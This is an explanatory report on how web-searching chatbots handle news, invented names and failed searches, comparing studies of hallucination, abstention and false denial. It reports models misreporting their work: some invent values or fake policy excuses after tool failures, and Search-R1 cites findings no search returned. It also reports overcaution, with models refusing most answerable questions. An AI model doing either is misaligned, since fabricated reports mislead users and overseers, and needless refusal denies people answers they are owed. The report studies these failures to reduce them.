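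On average, 88.1% of the answers were correct. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. One reason was that the chatbots often relied on English pages that gave different figures from the Hindi article.

Picking from five options is easier than answering an open question. On 6 April, the researchers asked one day's questions both ways, and accuracy fell from 87% with the options to about 71% without them. Some of the added errors may be abstentions rather than false answers, because the graders marked replies such as "I could not find..." as wrong.

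Three models sorted the 1,497 errors in the main test by cause. In 39% of them, the search found nothing adequate. In another 33%, it found a page on the right subject that gave different details. These shares are approximate, since all three models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors.

The category closest to a false denial is "inference override", in which the chatbot relied on its own reasoning or earlier beliefs over the evidence it had retrieved. It accounts for 123 errors, or about 1% of all answers. It made up 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with 6% to 10% for the others. Kaufman's excerpts also show Gemini 3 Pro calling real news "satire" in its reasoning. However, the category includes more ordinary mistakes, such as rounding 35.76 km to 40 km.

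Suzgun and colleagues have no category for rejecting a true premise, and their format would have hidden most errors of that kind. Each question presents the event as a fact and offers five answers, none of which is "this did not happen". A chatbot that treated the event as fictional could still choose the right answer.

The test was also favourable to the models, because BBC stories are prominent and other outlets often report the same events. A joke in a small forum has neither advantage. When the researchers switched off web search, the models' accuracy on the English questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

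### Questions with a false detail

Over four of the days, the researchers also gave four of the chatbots 100 English questions that each contained a false detail. These questions had a sixth option, such as "insufficient information to answer". One question asked for the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr., who had supposedly died at 84, but it was his father, the civil-rights leader, who had died. The sixth option was correct, but GPT-5 gave a name and cited a biography of the living son.

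In the table, the first column of figures covers all 2,100 ordinary questions, and the other two cover the questions with a false detail.

| Chatbot | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct despite a false detail | Noticed the false detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
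| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

Claude's reasoning often identified the false detail, but Claude still chose a wrong option. In some cases, Grok chose the right answer without mentioning the error.

GPT-5 accepted false premises far more often than it rejected them. But the test included no matching set of questions with surprising but true premises, so the results don't show whether the chatbots that were best at rejecting false news would also reject more real news.

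### Claims that fact-checkers had already examined

A test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard gave better results. The test, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, used 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

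On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, a reply had to challenge the falsehood at the start, assess the claim or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI did not meet this standard when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

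NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. For this comparison, it counted a reply as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the false story. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries above the search results failed more often. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them. Bing showed a summary for under half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15.

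The chatbots probably did better here than in February partly because fact-checkers had already debunked these stories, so a search could find their articles. A search is unlikely to find a page stating that Jesse Jackson Jr. did not die at 84. It may also have helped that half of NPR's questions were neutral and that the chatbots were five months newer.

This test can't detect false denials, because every story was false. A chatbot that called everything propaganda would have had a perfect score.

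From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, wrote a neutral question about each online claim they were checking. They put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing their article, and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. Many of the 39 entries name more than one model, and Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

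In most of the errors, the AI system accepted a fake picture as real or linked real footage to the wrong event. Only four of the 39 entries are clearly false denials, and two of those concern the same video. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and repeated this after the fact-check appeared. Grok denied that the political party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales. It also denied that Zohran Mamdani was the mayor of New York, in a reply that corrected an earlier mistake about him.

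False denials may be rare in this list because fact-checkers mostly investigate claims they suspect are false. The list still shows that one system can make both kinds of error, since Grok also accepted many fakes.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used their developer interfaces, not the products most people use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its own retest on the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But the fact-checks were online by then, and some models had already used them to correct their answers, so the retest doesn't show how Gemini would have answered on the website before the fact-checks existed.

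### Long answers with citations

Longer answers give a model more opportunities to make mistakes. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used 950 opening questions about legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and computer code. Another model, in the role of the user, generated two follow-up questions in each conversation. Every prompt included a request for citations.

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate, 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. For GPT-5.2 with step-by-step reasoning, search reduced the rate from 53.8% to 38.2%. But with search, Claude's rate for code rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2's rate for legal cases rose from 33.5% to 35.6%.

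The 30.2% figure for Claude is an average across four subjects, not the share of questions Claude answered wrongly. For law, research and medicine, Fan and colleagues sampled up to five factual claims from each reply and calculated the share that failed a check. For code, they calculated the share of replies that contained at least one invention, such as a software package that does not exist.

A factual claim failed if its source did not exist or did not support it. With search, Claude rarely invented sources. On the research questions, 7.0% of its claims had a faulty reference, while 29.5% included something the source did not support. Some of those claims may still be true, because a model can cite the wrong page for a correct fact. The models also could not directly open PDF files, the usual format for research papers.

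A smaller experiment in the same study included questions about real but little-known things, such as artworks shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations, and about invented artworks and papers. The models tended to abstain on the invented items but hallucinate about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess about obscure items because these, unlike invented ones, leave some trace in the training data.

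If this is right, models should be more likely to invent details about an old, obscure meme than to deny that it exists. A meme newer than the training cutoff is missing from the training data, just as an invented one would be, so models' caution about invented things may extend to it. In *PhantomBench* (2026), the models that abstained most on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones.

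### What a "hallucination rate" of 69% means

Another widely reported rate, from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), is easy to misread. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering, and measures what models can recall and whether they abstain when they cannot. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models and publishes the results.

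The main score on AA-Omniscience is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, with no penalty for abstaining. When the test came out in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), which means they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, at the start of November 2026 the top three in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were Gemini 4 Carbon with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

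The separate hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is roughly how often a model guesses instead of abstaining when it can't answer a question. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score (correct minus wrong) of 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong and the remaining 10% were partial answers or abstentions. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 22/32, or 69%, although fewer than a quarter of all its answers were wrong.

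The same arithmetic gives a very different picture of Gemini 4 Carbon. The figures marked "about" come from combining the published scores.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | About 59% |
| Wrong | About 22% | About 5% |
| Partial answer or abstention | About 10% | About 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | About 69% | 11% |

Claude answered more questions correctly than Gemini but made far more false statements. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three. This implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and abstained on a great many.

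These results provide little evidence about false denials in search. They don't show whether a model that guesses from memory will still guess after a search fails.

### What search does to abstention

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of search directly on nine models, using 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable ones are about things nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others contain a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

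When the models could search a copy of Wikipedia, their average accuracy on the answerable questions rose 13.3 percentage points, from 55.5% to 68.8%. Their abstention rate on the unanswerable questions fell 7.0 points, from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper reports these as changes of 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative changes.

Much of the fall in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. The harm from search was therefore small for most models, while the benefit was large and consistent.

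In a comparison of six models, they answered 72.3% of the answerable questions correctly with live web search and 71.4% with Wikipedia. But they abstained on fewer of the unanswerable questions with web search, 46.5% compared with 50.2% with Wikipedia.

The retrieved text seems to explain much of this. When it contained only evidence that a question had no answer, the models abstained correctly 89% to 99% of the time. When it contained only material that seemed to support an answer, they did so 16% to 20% of the time. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions contained evidence that there was no answer, since people rarely write about what is unknown. The same shortage of evidence affects searches for an invented meme.

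This study mainly concerns answers a model should not have given, which are closer to fabrications than to false denials. It also groups replies that need to be separated here, since "Tigers do not lay eggs" would count as an abstention even though it is a correct denial. The results therefore do not show whether search makes false denials more or less common.

### Which rates can be compared?

GPT-5's error rate depends heavily on the test. It gave wrong answers to 15% of ordinary questions about the February news and 81% of questions that included a false detail, so neither figure is its general error rate.

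The scoring matters just as much. These tests weren't designed to catch false denials, and some would give a model credit for denying things indiscriminately. The table shows how each test would score two replies that are easy to confuse.

| Test | "That does not exist" | "I could not find it" |
|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, ordinary questions | Not an option, and wrong in an open answer | Not an option, and wrong in an open answer |
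| Suzgun and colleagues, false details | Correct if it rejects the false detail | Correct if it leads to the sixth option |
| NPR | Correct | Not a successful debunk |
| Fan and colleagues | Checked only if the model cites a source | Not counted |
| Artificial Analysis | Wrong | No gain or loss in the net score |
| Xie and colleagues, unanswerable questions | Correct if the premise is false | Correct |

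The fairest comparisons are between systems that answered the same questions at the same time, with the same graders. In one such comparison, Gemini 3 Flash was clearly more accurate than GPT-5 on the February news. Its lead of 0.6 points over Grok 4 means little, because Gemini 3 Flash also generated the questions, and their wording may have been easier for it. Comparing one model with and without search is also fair, as with Claude Opus 4.5's 30.2% and 60.0%.

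That 30.2% is not comparable with the quarter of replies that failed NPR's test, because the first is mainly a share of claims and the second is a share of whole replies. The stale-answer and over-closure rates in earlier sections have different denominators from both.

Researchers also choose hard questions on purpose, because easy ones no longer separate the best models. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA's short factual questions. They wanted a test that remained difficult even with search, so their error rates will be higher than those in ordinary use. Google likewise objected that NPR's questions were "rare". That objection is reasonable for an overall error rate, but questions about new or obscure things are also rare.

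Some recorded errors would not mislead anyone. The BBC reported that the television series *Dawson's Creek* had averaged about six million viewers. Grok calculated 4.95 million from the figures for each season, chose "five million", and was marked wrong. GPT-5 selected the wrong letter on another question but then gave the right answer in its explanation. Graders can also make mistakes. Fan and colleagues used a model to check whether sources supported claims, and it agreed with human reviewers 87.9% of the time.

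Results also depend on which version of a product is tested. *Wired* used free versions for its questions about the raid on Caracas, whereas Full Fact used developer interfaces, as did Suzgun and colleagues. A free product may run a smaller model, and in the February test GPT-4o mini was 16 points less accurate than GPT-5. A developer interface may also use different instructions or search settings from the consumer app.

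These rates also go out of date quickly. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since the February test. Companies sometimes correct individual answers, so repeating a published question may only test the corrected answer. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them.

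## Which changes to search tools and answers reduce the errors?

Developers can prevent some of these errors without retraining the model by changing what the search tool returns and how the reply reports a failed search. The first problem to fix is that the search tool returns results even when none are relevant, so the model has no sign that the search failed.

### A search tool that can report failure

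Chandradevan and colleagues tested what happens when the search tool returns a short message instead of irrelevant passages. They used an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and 557 questions with short factual answers. The questions included 257 from a collection of real Google queries and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two articles. The researchers ran each question with the full index, and again after removing the articles that contained the answer and any other passage that mentioned it. They checked all 266,969 passages that the agents received after this removal, and none contained the answer.

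Seven agents answered the questions, with up to eight searches each. When the answer was missing from the index, the tool returned either its normal results or one of five messages. The researchers' program had data on which questions had lost their sources, so it detected failed searches perfectly.

The table covers only the runs with the answer missing, and averages the results across the two sets of questions. The message in these runs was that the search had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. "Instruction" means normal results plus a system prompt that told the agent to answer "unknown" if the results did not support an answer.

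| Agent | Abstained, normal results | Abstained, instruction | Abstained, message | Wrong, normal results | Wrong, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 62% | Under 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 50% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 51% | 47% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | Not tested | 1% | 96% | 94% |

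Across the two Qwen models and Haiku, the message raised abstention from 24.4% to 83.7% and reduced wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. The instruction raised abstention only to 32.3%. When the agents received normal results, 65% of their wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage, so the message may help partly by removing those passages. The message did not reduce accuracy on answerable questions, but only because the perfect detector never triggered it for those questions.

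The message had little effect on Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which mostly answered from memory. After the message, 39% of their answers were correct without any supporting passage and about 43% were wrong. The instruction in the system prompt had more effect, raising their abstention rate from 1.4% to 17.3%. The message raised the abstention rate of the seventh agent, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 7% to 14%.

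A correct answer from memory can be more useful than an abstention. The models could easily have learned the answers to these questions in training, because the questions come from collections that are several years old and concern facts in Wikipedia. But a model that relies on memory can only guess about a week-old meme.

Search-R1's developers trained this small model to search by rewarding answers that exactly matched the correct one, and it never earned a reward for "unknown". The failure message made it search more often, but it still answered nearly every time. In 72% of its wrong runs, its reasoning included a supposed finding that no search had returned. For example, after four failed searches its reasoning included "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius". This is true in *Hamlet*, but the searches had returned only the failure message.

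### Why the wording of the message matters

The next table gives the average abstention rate of the two Qwen models and Haiku for each kind of output.

| What the tool returned | Abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Normal results | 24.4% |
| Normal results below a warning that they may be irrelevant | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| The code "NULL_RESULT" | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7% |
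| The code, the explanation and a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

The warning probably had so little effect because the models could still copy from the irrelevant passages. The suggestion made the most difference for Haiku, which abstained 57% of the time with the explanation alone and 81% when the suggestion was added. The system prompt already allowed "unknown" as an answer, but the suggestion repeated this when the model had to decide what to do.

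The researchers left out yes-or-no questions, so the experiment did not measure false denials. If a user asks whether Trolley Heron is a real meme, a bare "no results" could lead the model to answer "no". The explanation might prevent this because it adds that the index may lack the information, but nobody appears to have tested it on yes-or-no questions.

### Detecting a failed search

A real search tool has to estimate from its results whether a search has failed. Chandradevan and colleagues tried several ways of doing this:

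- a statistical formula based on 14 features of the relevance scores, such as the top score and how far the others fall below it
- a reranker, which is a model that scores how well each passage matches the query, with the message appearing if even the best score is low
- the same reranker with a looser threshold, so that the message appears more often
- a language model that judges whether each passage could support an answer, discards the others, and triggers the message if none is left

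The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, again averaged over the two sets of questions. A question counts as detected, or as a false alarm, if the message appeared at least once while the agent was working on it.

| Detector | Unanswerable questions detected | Abstained on unanswerable questions | False alarms on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Formula | 27% | 26% | 6% |
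| Reranker | 33% | 31% | 5% |
| Reranker, looser threshold | 54% | 45% | 10% |
| Language model | 66% | 55% | 31% |
| Perfect detector | 100% | 94% | 0% |

Abstention rose almost in step with detection, so this model's main obstacle is recognising that a search has failed. This is hard because a passage can match a query well without answering it, as a news report about a real heron in a supermarket would.

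The scores still contain some useful information, and checking them takes almost no time. *Your Retriever Already Knows* (2026) tested a similar method on images of document pages and found that it offered the best balance of speed and quality in that setting.

False alarms can lower accuracy. With the language model as detector, Haiku received at least one false alarm on 52% of the answerable HotpotQA questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 54.0% to 45.3%. The milder detectors reduced accuracy much less.

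The balance also depends on how often searches fail, and a detector that looks good when half of the questions are unanswerable can do more harm than good when few are. Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 questions and its index can answer 900 of them. At the rates in the table, the reranker with the looser threshold would detect 54 of the 100 unanswerable questions but raise false alarms on about 90 of the 900 answerable ones. The language model would detect 66 and raise about 280 false alarms. Not every false alarm would lose a correct answer, because the assistant might search again or might have been wrong anyway.

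### Labels for different kinds of missing evidence

A model cannot determine from a single failure message why it has no evidence. Song (2026) proposes in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* that software attach one of four labels to each piece of evidence an agent needs. The table includes example replies for Trolley Heron.

| Label | What happened | A reply it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The lookup returned the information | "It is a meme about a heron in a supermarket trolley, according to this thread." |
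| Empty match | The lookup worked but found nothing | "I searched and found no page about it." |
| Lookup error | The lookup failed | "The search did not work, so I could not check." |
| Stale | The evidence is too old | "The list of memes I checked is a month old." |

If any required evidence is unresolved, the agent must name what is missing and either abstain or pass the decision to a person. Software must never turn an empty match or a lookup error into a default value such as "false". Whether an empty match justifies a "no" depends on the source's coverage. The completeness certificates of Min and colleagues are based on the same idea.

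Song offers little evidence that the labels work with language models. One of the two case studies is an ordinary program, with no language model, that divides electricity demand between two data centres. In one of its three tests, the demand is 600 kilowatts, one centre can supply 400, and the record for the other is missing. The usual version treats the missing record as zero and reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts. The version with labels reports insufficient evidence and names the missing centre. The other case study uses invented numbers, as Song acknowledges.

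In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler signal on real models. Their main analysis covers 688 questions about fictional internal records, such as a bank account balance. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to use a tool for each question, and the tool always returned something unusable. They called a reply dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's output did not support, or invented a reason for withholding one, such as a company policy.

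When the system prompt told the model to base its answer on the tool's output, 14.1% of replies were dishonest. None were dishonest when the output carried an error status. When the status was "ok", the rate was 8.1% for empty results, 18.6% for outdated ones, and 45.3% when "[REDACTED]" replaced the value. Developers can therefore avoid many fabrications by passing on to the model the errors their software already detects, such as a search that timed out.

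The researchers then required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. This reduced dishonest replies to 0.87%, while adding an instruction to check the output reduced them only to 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues think the status line worked better because it gives the model an accepted alternative to answering. The suggestion to answer "unknown" may have helped Haiku for the same reason.

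However, no question in this test had a usable result. A model that wrote "FAILED" every time would have gotten a perfect score, so the test doesn't show how often the status line would make a model reject good evidence. "FAILED" also covers both errors and empty results, so the four separate labels remain untested.

Web search makes the labels harder to apply. If a search for the meme returns ten pages about birds, the list isn't empty, so something must judge that none of the pages is about the meme before the "empty match" label can be applied. The label can therefore be no more reliable than the detectors in the previous table.

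### Does the retrieved text contain an answer?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which many of these detectors build on, defines retrieved text as sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the text. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

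A developer can apply this test before the model replies, since it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro as an automatic rater, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 examples. In their tests, retrieved text made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% without the text to 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 19%.

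Making a model abstain whenever the rater labels the text insufficient would lose many correct answers. The models, all from 2024, answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, partly from memory and partly by luck. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the rater's label with the model's confidence in its answer and had the model abstain when the combined score was low. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by at most 2% to 10%, depending on the model and the questions.

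Later work shows that prompting a model to detect missing evidence is unreliable. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models that were told to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40% to 99% of the questions that lacked sufficient evidence. Some also refused up to 30% of the answerable questions.

Chen and colleagues built a small, fast checker called RINSE. It scores evidence by checking whether the text covers every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model's internal numbers suggest that the passages are sufficient together. In pairs of sufficient and insufficient evidence, RINSE gave the sufficient side the higher score 83.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-6 Luna, with the prompt from Joren and colleagues, reached 78.4%.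 The comparison favours RINSE because Luna gave only yes-or-no labels. Both sides got the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs, and each tie counted as half a point.

When the researchers used RINSE to decide whether to call the 12 models, the share of questions with insufficient evidence that the models answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%. This improvement was modest, and the models also answered substantially fewer of the questions with sufficient evidence, 78.3% instead of 86.1%.

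They also warn that tests of such checkers can easily mislead. In one collection, counting the words that a question shared with a passage was enough to separate answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3% of the time. The figure was only 57.3% when people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage. Searches for memes are closer to this harder case, because irrelevant results usually share words with the question.

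Wrongly rejecting sufficient evidence does less harm if the system then searches again instead of abstaining immediately. *S2G-RAG* (2026) uses a model to judge the evidence after each search and list what is missing to guide the next query. On HotpotQA, the model wrongly accepted 6% of insufficient evidence and wrongly rejected 32% of sufficient evidence. Many of those rejections would only cause an unnecessary search, although the system may still give up if it reaches its search limit.

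Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, also make the system specify what is missing. Their method, CERTIFY, breaks a question into the facts needed to answer it. To decide which of two films came out first, for example, it needs both release dates. It searches for each date separately and checks that the page is about the right film. If it finds only one date, it declines to answer and reports which date is missing.

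Zhang and Sun removed a necessary fact from the index to see whether CERTIFY would identify it. Where this could be checked, it named the right fact 87.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% for a random choice. The method is slow, making about 17 to 22 model calls per question. It is also cautious, and answered only about 38% of the answerable questions in the harder of the two main sets. It depends on dividing the question correctly, and dividing helps less with a question like "Does this meme exist?", which involves only one fact.

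Checks like these don't establish that the text is true. Joren and colleagues deliberately count a text as sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong. A sufficiency check would therefore accept the blog article that invented a Google update, because the article answers the question clearly. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, altered passages to support a wrong answer and gave them to three small models with instructions to abstain when necessary. The models abstained reliably when evidence was missing, but when it was misleading they answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. An extra check for conflicts reduced the share of questions answered from 41.6% to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers.

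None of these studies measured false denials. If a search for the meme Trolley Heron returns only ten pages about birds, those pages are insufficient, under Joren and colleagues' definition, to answer either "yes" or "no" when a user asks whether the meme exists. But an automatic rater could make the mistake Min and colleagues found in their models, and treat the meme's absence from those pages as support for "no".

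### How to report a failed search

When a search fails, a useful system tells the user what it searched, what it may have missed and what would settle the question. Zhang and Sun point out that users have nothing to act on if a system declines to answer without saying what is missing.

Perplexity's reply about the raid on Caracas is a good one to rewrite. It told the user that credible reporting did not support the premise and suggested that misinformation was to blame. Suppose the system had run two searches that morning and found only older pages. It could have replied:

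> I searched for "US invasion Venezuela" and "Maduro captured" at 8:50 a.m. Eastern time on 3 January. The newest page I found is from 31 December and describes Maduro as president. My results may not include reports from the last few hours, so I can't tell whether this has happened. A current report from a major news agency or a statement from either government would settle it.

The search details in this example are invented. The reply gives the older information with its date and avoids speculating about why the user believes the news. Unlike "I found no evidence of this," it makes clear that the question remains open. For such a major event, the system should search again before sending even this reply, since accurate reports were already online.

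If the system had not searched, its reply would have to include "I have not searched the web, and my training data ends before this date." For Trolley Heron, a shorter reply is enough: "I found no page about this meme, but it may be too new or obscure for my search. If you have a link to a post, I can look at it."

The details of the search must come from the software's own record, because a model that writes them from memory could invent them. Search-R1, for example, reported findings in its reasoning from searches that had returned nothing. Page design can also mislead readers. Song gives the example of an interface that displays "insufficient evidence" on a green card marked "Confirmed", and proposes that an interface should never show more certainty than the system behind it has.

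Such a reply would be tiresome if the assistant always gave it. When the evidence justifies a denial, it is better to say "no" and explain why.

### Do search results help readers notice errors?

Many assistants show sources beside their answers, but these help only if readers use them. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested this in an online experiment with 560 people in the United States. Each person rated the accuracy of nine answers written by language models on a scale from 1 to 5. Three answers were correct, three had minor errors and three had major errors.

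Some participants saw only the questions and answers. Others also saw the top three Google results for each question, and the rest had to run a Google search themselves. The table gives the average accuracy ratings.

| What participants had | Correct answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results beside the answer | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
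| Their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search results made people more sceptical of wrong answers, by about the same amount. Only people who searched for themselves rated correct answers slightly higher, and they were also more confident in those ratings. Even with search results, people rated answers with minor errors above the middle of the scale, so they missed most subtle mistakes.

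Search results also lowered people's opinion of the model, from 3.55 to about 3.3 out of 5. This may give companies a commercial reason not to make checking too easy, although people who choose to check an answer may react differently from people paid to do so.

The experiment provides little evidence about failed searches, because about 91% of the results contained a correct answer. Someone who checks an assistant's false denial of a new meme by searching the same way may get the same useless pages, which would do little to expose the error.

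Nobody appears to have tested advice for readers in this situation, but the evidence so far suggests some simple steps for anyone whose assistant replies that something does not exist:

- Look for sources in the reply. If there are none, ask the assistant to search the web, or search yourself.
- Open the sources and see whether they support the denial. The pages that Google linked beside its claim that DOGE was fictional did not.
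- Search for other names, and look on the site or app where you first saw the thing, since it may not be in any search index.
- If you find a page, paste its text into the chat and repeat your question. Models made far fewer errors in tests that put the page directly in the prompt, whereas simply insisting did not help the user who asked ChatGPT about the iPhone 16 Pro.
- If you still find nothing, treat the question as open, unless a reliable source identifies the thing as invented or it is so prominent that a search would almost certainly have found it.

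## Can models learn to admit that they found nothing without denying real things?

Training can make a model abstain more often, but if it learns to reject unfamiliar names, it may also reject real ones. It can't distinguish a new meme from one a user has just invented until a search finds something. The harm depends on how many of the questions concern real things.

In this example with made-up numbers, an assistant gets 1,000 questions, 900 about real things and 100 about invented ones. The table compares a credulous model with a sceptical one.

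| | Credulous model | Sceptical model |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricates an account of an invented thing | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Denies a real thing | 9 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Total errors | 69 | 100 |

In use, the sceptical model makes 31 more errors than the credulous one, even though its error rate on a test made only of invented things is 10% instead of 60%. It would make fewer errors only if invented things made up more than about 15% of the questions. With these numbers, it could also be the better choice if a fabrication did more than 1.6 times as much harm as a false denial.

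The sceptical model would improve greatly if it replied "I could not find it" in the 90 cases where it now denies something real. Several research groups have tried to train models to do this, and others have built tests of how well models already do it.

### Tests with invented names

*PhantomBench* contains 62,411 names of things that do not exist. The researchers made technical terms by joining pieces of real words and using the result to replace a word in a real term. They joined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". They named events, works and places by combining a common pattern with a rarer phrase from the same category, which produced the conference name "Methods in Intelligent Human". They then discarded any name that appeared in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words)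 from web pages, books, papers and code.

They tested 21 models without web search, six of them on the full set. Those six hallucinated in 16.2% of replies when asked whether the thing existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. A question about meaning assumes that the thing exists, and the models often accepted that assumption. The next table gives results for some of the models on a smaller set of about 1,000 invented terms.

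| Model | Hallucinated when asked if it exists | Hallucinated when asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |

The gap is not universal. On invented events, works and places, Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated 29% of the time with either question.

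The researchers also asked eight models about real things, some common (at least 500 mentions in Dolma) and some rare (no more than 15). The models that abstained most on invented names, including Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Abstention on invented names correlated more strongly with abstention on rare real names (0.755) than with abstention on common ones (0.322), so models seem to treat a rare real thing much like an invented one.

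This is worrying for anyone asking about an obscure meme, but it does not prove that the models deny that rare things exist. The researchers counted a reply as an abstention whether it admitted ignorance or said that the thing did not exist, and they did not publish separate figures for the two.

Their filter may also treat real names as invented, because Dolma is large but incomplete. They acknowledge that some of their names may be real and that Dolma ends in 2023. If their program had combined "trolley" with "heron", the name would probably have passed the filter, and a model that explained the meme correctly would have been marked wrong.

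### Invented names and answerable questions together

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models for both kinds of error, using questions about invented species, medicines, businesses, events and products, as well as short questions that Wikipedia answers. The researchers made the species and medicine names by swapping words between real names, then checked the results against large databases. Language models proposed the other names, and the researchers used Brave's search engine to check that these were not real names.

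The "accepted" column shows how often a model treated an invented thing as real. The other columns cover the Wikipedia questions.

| Model | Accepted invented things | Refused answerable questions | Answered them correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | 57% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 83% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 30% | 16% | 18% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 37% | 57% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% | 53% |
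| Mistral 7B | 86% | 8% | 17% |

The three models that accepted the fewest invented things, all from the Llama 3.1 family, each refused more than half of the answerable questions. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the best models here at rejecting invented things, refused 83% of the answerable questions. GPT-4o was mediocre at rejecting invented things, but it refused 4% of the answerable questions and answered over half correctly.

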